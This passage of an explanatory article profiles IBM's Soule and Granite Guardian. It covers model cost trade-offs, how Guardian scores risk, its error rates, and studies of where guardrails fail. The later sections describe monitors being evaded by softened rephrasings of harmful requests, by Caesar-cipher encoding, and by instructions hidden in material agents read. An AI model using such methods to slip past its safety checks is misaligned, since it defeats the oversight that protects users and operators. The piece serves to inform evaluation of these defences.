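| Small model for 80 tasks, large for 20 | 80 × 1 + 20 × 20 | 480 |
| The same, with 10 failures rerun on the large model | 480 + 10 × 20 | 680 |

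Even with the reruns, the company saves about two-thirds. At these prices, the small model is worth trying first on any task where it has more than a 5 per cent chance of success, as long as the company can tell when it has failed. If nobody notices the ten failures, the bill stays at 480, but the saving disappears once each mistake costs more than 152 units to fix.

Soule wants developers to compete on this kind of calculation. She was tired of them spending huge sums on computing to raise a leaderboard score by 0.02. She told Practical AI that she was "most obsessed" with the efficient frontier, a curve showing the best performance available at each cost. Customers could pay for a large model and a lot of reasoning on valuable tasks, and use a small model with little reasoning for the rest. Eventually she wants software to make that choice.

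Judging models by performance relative to price suits IBM, which doesn't make the most capable ones, but it also suits customers, who pay for every request. Customers would still need to measure performance on their own work, because plotting a benchmark against price doesn't make it more useful if it doesn't resemble that work.

By October 2025, Soule was recommending Granite for the simpler steps of a job and large models from Anthropic or Mistral for the complicated parts, as she told RedMonk. In the example above, the 20 hard tasks account for 400 of the 480 units, so the large model's vendor would still get most of the money.

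### Generative computing

IBM calls this style of building generative computing, which it announced at its Think conference in May 2025. Soule explained it in *IBM Think 2025, OpenAI Windsurf acquisition, reasoning models and hallucinations*, an IBM podcast episode (2025). She said developers had come to rely on "essay prompts", pages of instructions that are written to suit one model and are hard to maintain. She calls it the YOLO method when someone sends all of these instructions to a model at once and hopes for the best.

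In generative computing, the model is one component of an ordinary program. The program controls the order of steps, gives the model small tasks and checks the results. To process an invoice, for example, it might use the model to extract the amounts, use normal code to check that they add up, and only then use the model to draft a reply.

Small models are cheap enough for the program to run one several times and keep the best answer. In the earlier example, five attempts would cost 5 units instead of 20. If a model gets a question right 70 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8 per cent. The real chance is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the program still has to pick out the right answer.

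IBM's own tests show how difficult that is. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, IBM Research's documentation for its newest checking model, describes a test in which the model chose among several answers to problems in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The model scored 70.3 overall, slightly ahead of the four others compared. Choosing the best answer every time would have scored 81.5.

Splitting up a job can also multiply errors. If a program has ten steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole job is right only about 60 per cent of the time. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, an IBM colleague on the May 2025 panel, made a similar point about models that reason in several steps. Soule's answer is to check the work between steps. Checking a sum or a date format is easy, but checking whether a request is dangerous or a summary is faithful to its source is much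 harder.

### How Granite Guardian works

IBM built Granite Guardian for these harder checks. In IBM's *OpenAI o3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Brundage/Marcus AI bet* (2025), Tim Hwang asked Soule whether models would eventually be safe enough to use without a separate checker. She said nobody could guarantee safety. She expected developers to build more safeguards into the models, but still wanted "an independent check on model outputs".

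Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, described the first version, which IBM made by fine-tuning Granite 3.0 models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. A check has four steps:

1. The application sends Guardian the user's request, the main model's answer or both. If the answer should be based on particular documents, it sends those too.
2. It adds the definition of one risk, such as violence, social bias or jailbreaking (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules), and asks whether the text fits it.
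3. Guardian answers yes or no. The software also works out a risk score, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), from the probabilities that Guardian gave to the two words.
4. If the score is above a threshold that the company has chosen, the application can block the text or ask a person to look at it.

Guardian only needs to read text, so it can monitor any company's model. Soule gave OpenAI's as an example.

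To train Guardian, IBM had three people label each of about 7,000 pairs of requests and answers, then had them label another 1,000 that were hard for an early version to classify. IBM also generated harmless requests that sound violent, such as how to smash a ball in tennis, and disguised harmful ones using 24 strategies. For examples of unsupported claims, it used a language model to write plausible but wrong answers to questions about a document.

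Later versions of Guardian also check an agent's requests to other software. On Practical AI, Soule gave the example of an agent looking her up in a staff database. She lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but the agent might enter Cambridge in the UK. The database would then return the wrong information, and the agent would use it without detecting the error. Guardian can compare the lookup with the conversation and flag the mismatch, if the conversation contains the right city.

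### How often Guardian is wrong

Padhi and colleagues tested Guardian on more than 11,000 requests and answers from public safety tests, about two-fifths of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 73.5 per cent of the harmful items, and 78.1 per cent of the items it flagged were harmful. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random harmful item a higher risk score than a random harmless one, was 0.871. The best rival, one of Meta's Llama Guard models, scored 0.841.

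Google's ShieldGemma models caught fewer than 30 per cent of the harmful items, but the comparison was probably unfair, because IBM had them check only for "dangerous content" and the tests also covered other harms, such as hate speech. In detecting unsupported claims, Guardian came second to a specialist model, with an average AUC of 0.854 against 0.873.

These error rates matter more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. With the threshold set so that Guardian wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of harmless items, it caught 68 per cent of harmful ones. If a company received 10,000 requests and 100 were harmful, Guardian would, at the same rates, catch 68, miss 32 and raise 990 false alarms, so about 94 per cent of its alarms would be false. Everyday business requests may be easier to judge than test questions, which would improve the result. The company could raise the threshold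 to reduce false alarms, but Guardian would then miss more harmful requests.

IBM released Guardian 4.1 in April 2026. The table compares it with two earlier versions of the same size. The newer two of the three were run in their faster mode, in which they don't write out their reasoning. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on good examples and its accuracy on bad ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

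| Version | Harmful content (F1) | Claims unsupported by documents (balanced accuracy) | Faulty software requests (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Guardian 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Guardian 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Guardian has become much better at spotting mistakes like the one in Soule's Cambridge example, but it is no better than version 3.1 at detecting harmful content. Even on software requests, its balanced accuracy is 0.79, an average error rate of 21 per cent. Version 4.1 improved most at applying rules that customers write themselves, with its score on one test rising from 0.46 to 0.84. IBM Research warns that it trained and tested the model only in English, that attackers may be able to manipulate it, and that its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a verdict.

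Outside benchmarks support IBM's claim that Guardian compares well with similar models. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets in several languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Guardian models took six of the top ten places in 2025. The best four scored 85 or 86 per cent, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76 and 82.

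*Poly-Guard* (2025) was a harder test. On questions based on the EU's AI Act, two Guardian models had average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.63, compared with 0.28 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. But the larger Guardian model's scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.81 depending on the rule, so a company can't assume that a model with a good average will do well on the risk it cares about.

### What a separate check can miss

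A separate safety model is most useful if it catches what the main model gets wrong. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests in softer and blunter versions. For 470 of them, Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, refused the bluntest version but answered a softer one. Four guardrail models each let through between 195 and 422 of those 470 in a version that Qwen answered, and most of the answers were harmful. Granite Guardian was not among the four, but it could have the same weakness. It may also share blind spots with the main model when that is another Granite model.

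Attackers can also hide a request from the checker. *TRACE* (2026) evaluated 18 guardrail models and found them vulnerable to requests written in simple codes such as a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.

Agents are a newer problem. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, found that some open guardrail models showed promise at detecting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, but it also found "critical gaps" in protecting the agent's requests to other software. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) noted that researchers had hardly studied how well guardrails work when an agent uses tools over many steps.

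Guardian also works only where someone chooses to run it. It can help a bank protect itself from malicious customers and from its own model's mistakes, but a person who downloads an open model to misuse it can leave Guardian out.

### Voices, agents and misplaced trust

When a checker misses errors, users have to catch them, and they are less likely to do so if the product encourages them to trust it. Soule raised this problem in the May 2024 episode transcribed by Learning Library. OpenAI had just demonstrated an assistant that many listeners thought sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend her voice. Soule said that a good chart shows error bars when the data is uncertain, and that people should likewise be able to judge from a model's voice how far to trust it. She didn't want to rule out human voices, but thought a "very flirtatious" one was wrong for a tool.

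She suspected that training could cause a similar problem in written answers. In the May 2025 episode, the panel discussed reports that newer reasoning models were hallucinating, or making false statements, more often. Soule suggested that people prefer long, persuasive explanations and are bad at checking them, so training on human preferences produces longer answers with more room for error. She was guessing, and her colleague Skyler Speakman said OpenAI didn't know the cause either.

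With agents, misplaced trust can lead to bad actions as well as bad answers. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could use a web browser and work on a task while the user was away. Soule hadn't tried it, but on IBM's podcast she called it a big step forward in how people use AI. She wondered how much it could do alone if it had to keep asking for permission. She did not think it was ready for "any sort of enterprise deployment", mainly because of security. She expected OpenAI to fix the problems in consumer use first, where the stakes were low.

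IBM had a commercial interest in agents. Two months earlier, it had launched more than 150 ready-made agents for businesses. So Soule was objecting to giving a general-purpose agent a user's logins, not to companies using agents.

### How her forecasts have fared

Soule's forecast about hallucinations has held up. In January 2025 she said she would not bet on anyone solving them soon, because she thought that would take major changes to models' training data or design. In 2026 IBM was still working on ways to detect hallucinations.

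Her forecast for small models is harder to check. In early 2025 she said on IBM's podcast that small models would eventually run "80 percent to 90 percent" of generative AI workflows, but gave no date. There seems to be no public count of business tasks by model size, and developers of closed models rarely say how large their models are. Spending figures would not settle the question either, because small models cost less per task. In the cost example, they do 80 per cent of the tasks for 17 per cent of the money.

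Soule's forecast about mathematics was too cautious. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. She was impressed that Google's model had worked within the contest's time limit, whereas an earlier system had sometimes needed days for one problem, but she expected "incremental change" in the field, not a sudden breakthrough. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same branch of mathematics.

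Few businesses need a proof about focusing waves, so this hardly weakens her view that small models can do most everyday work. But it casts doubt on her assumption that the hardest tasks have less business value. If the most capable models bring similar advances to engineering or drug research, the 20 per cent of tasks that Granite isn't designed for could be worth more than the other 80 per cent.
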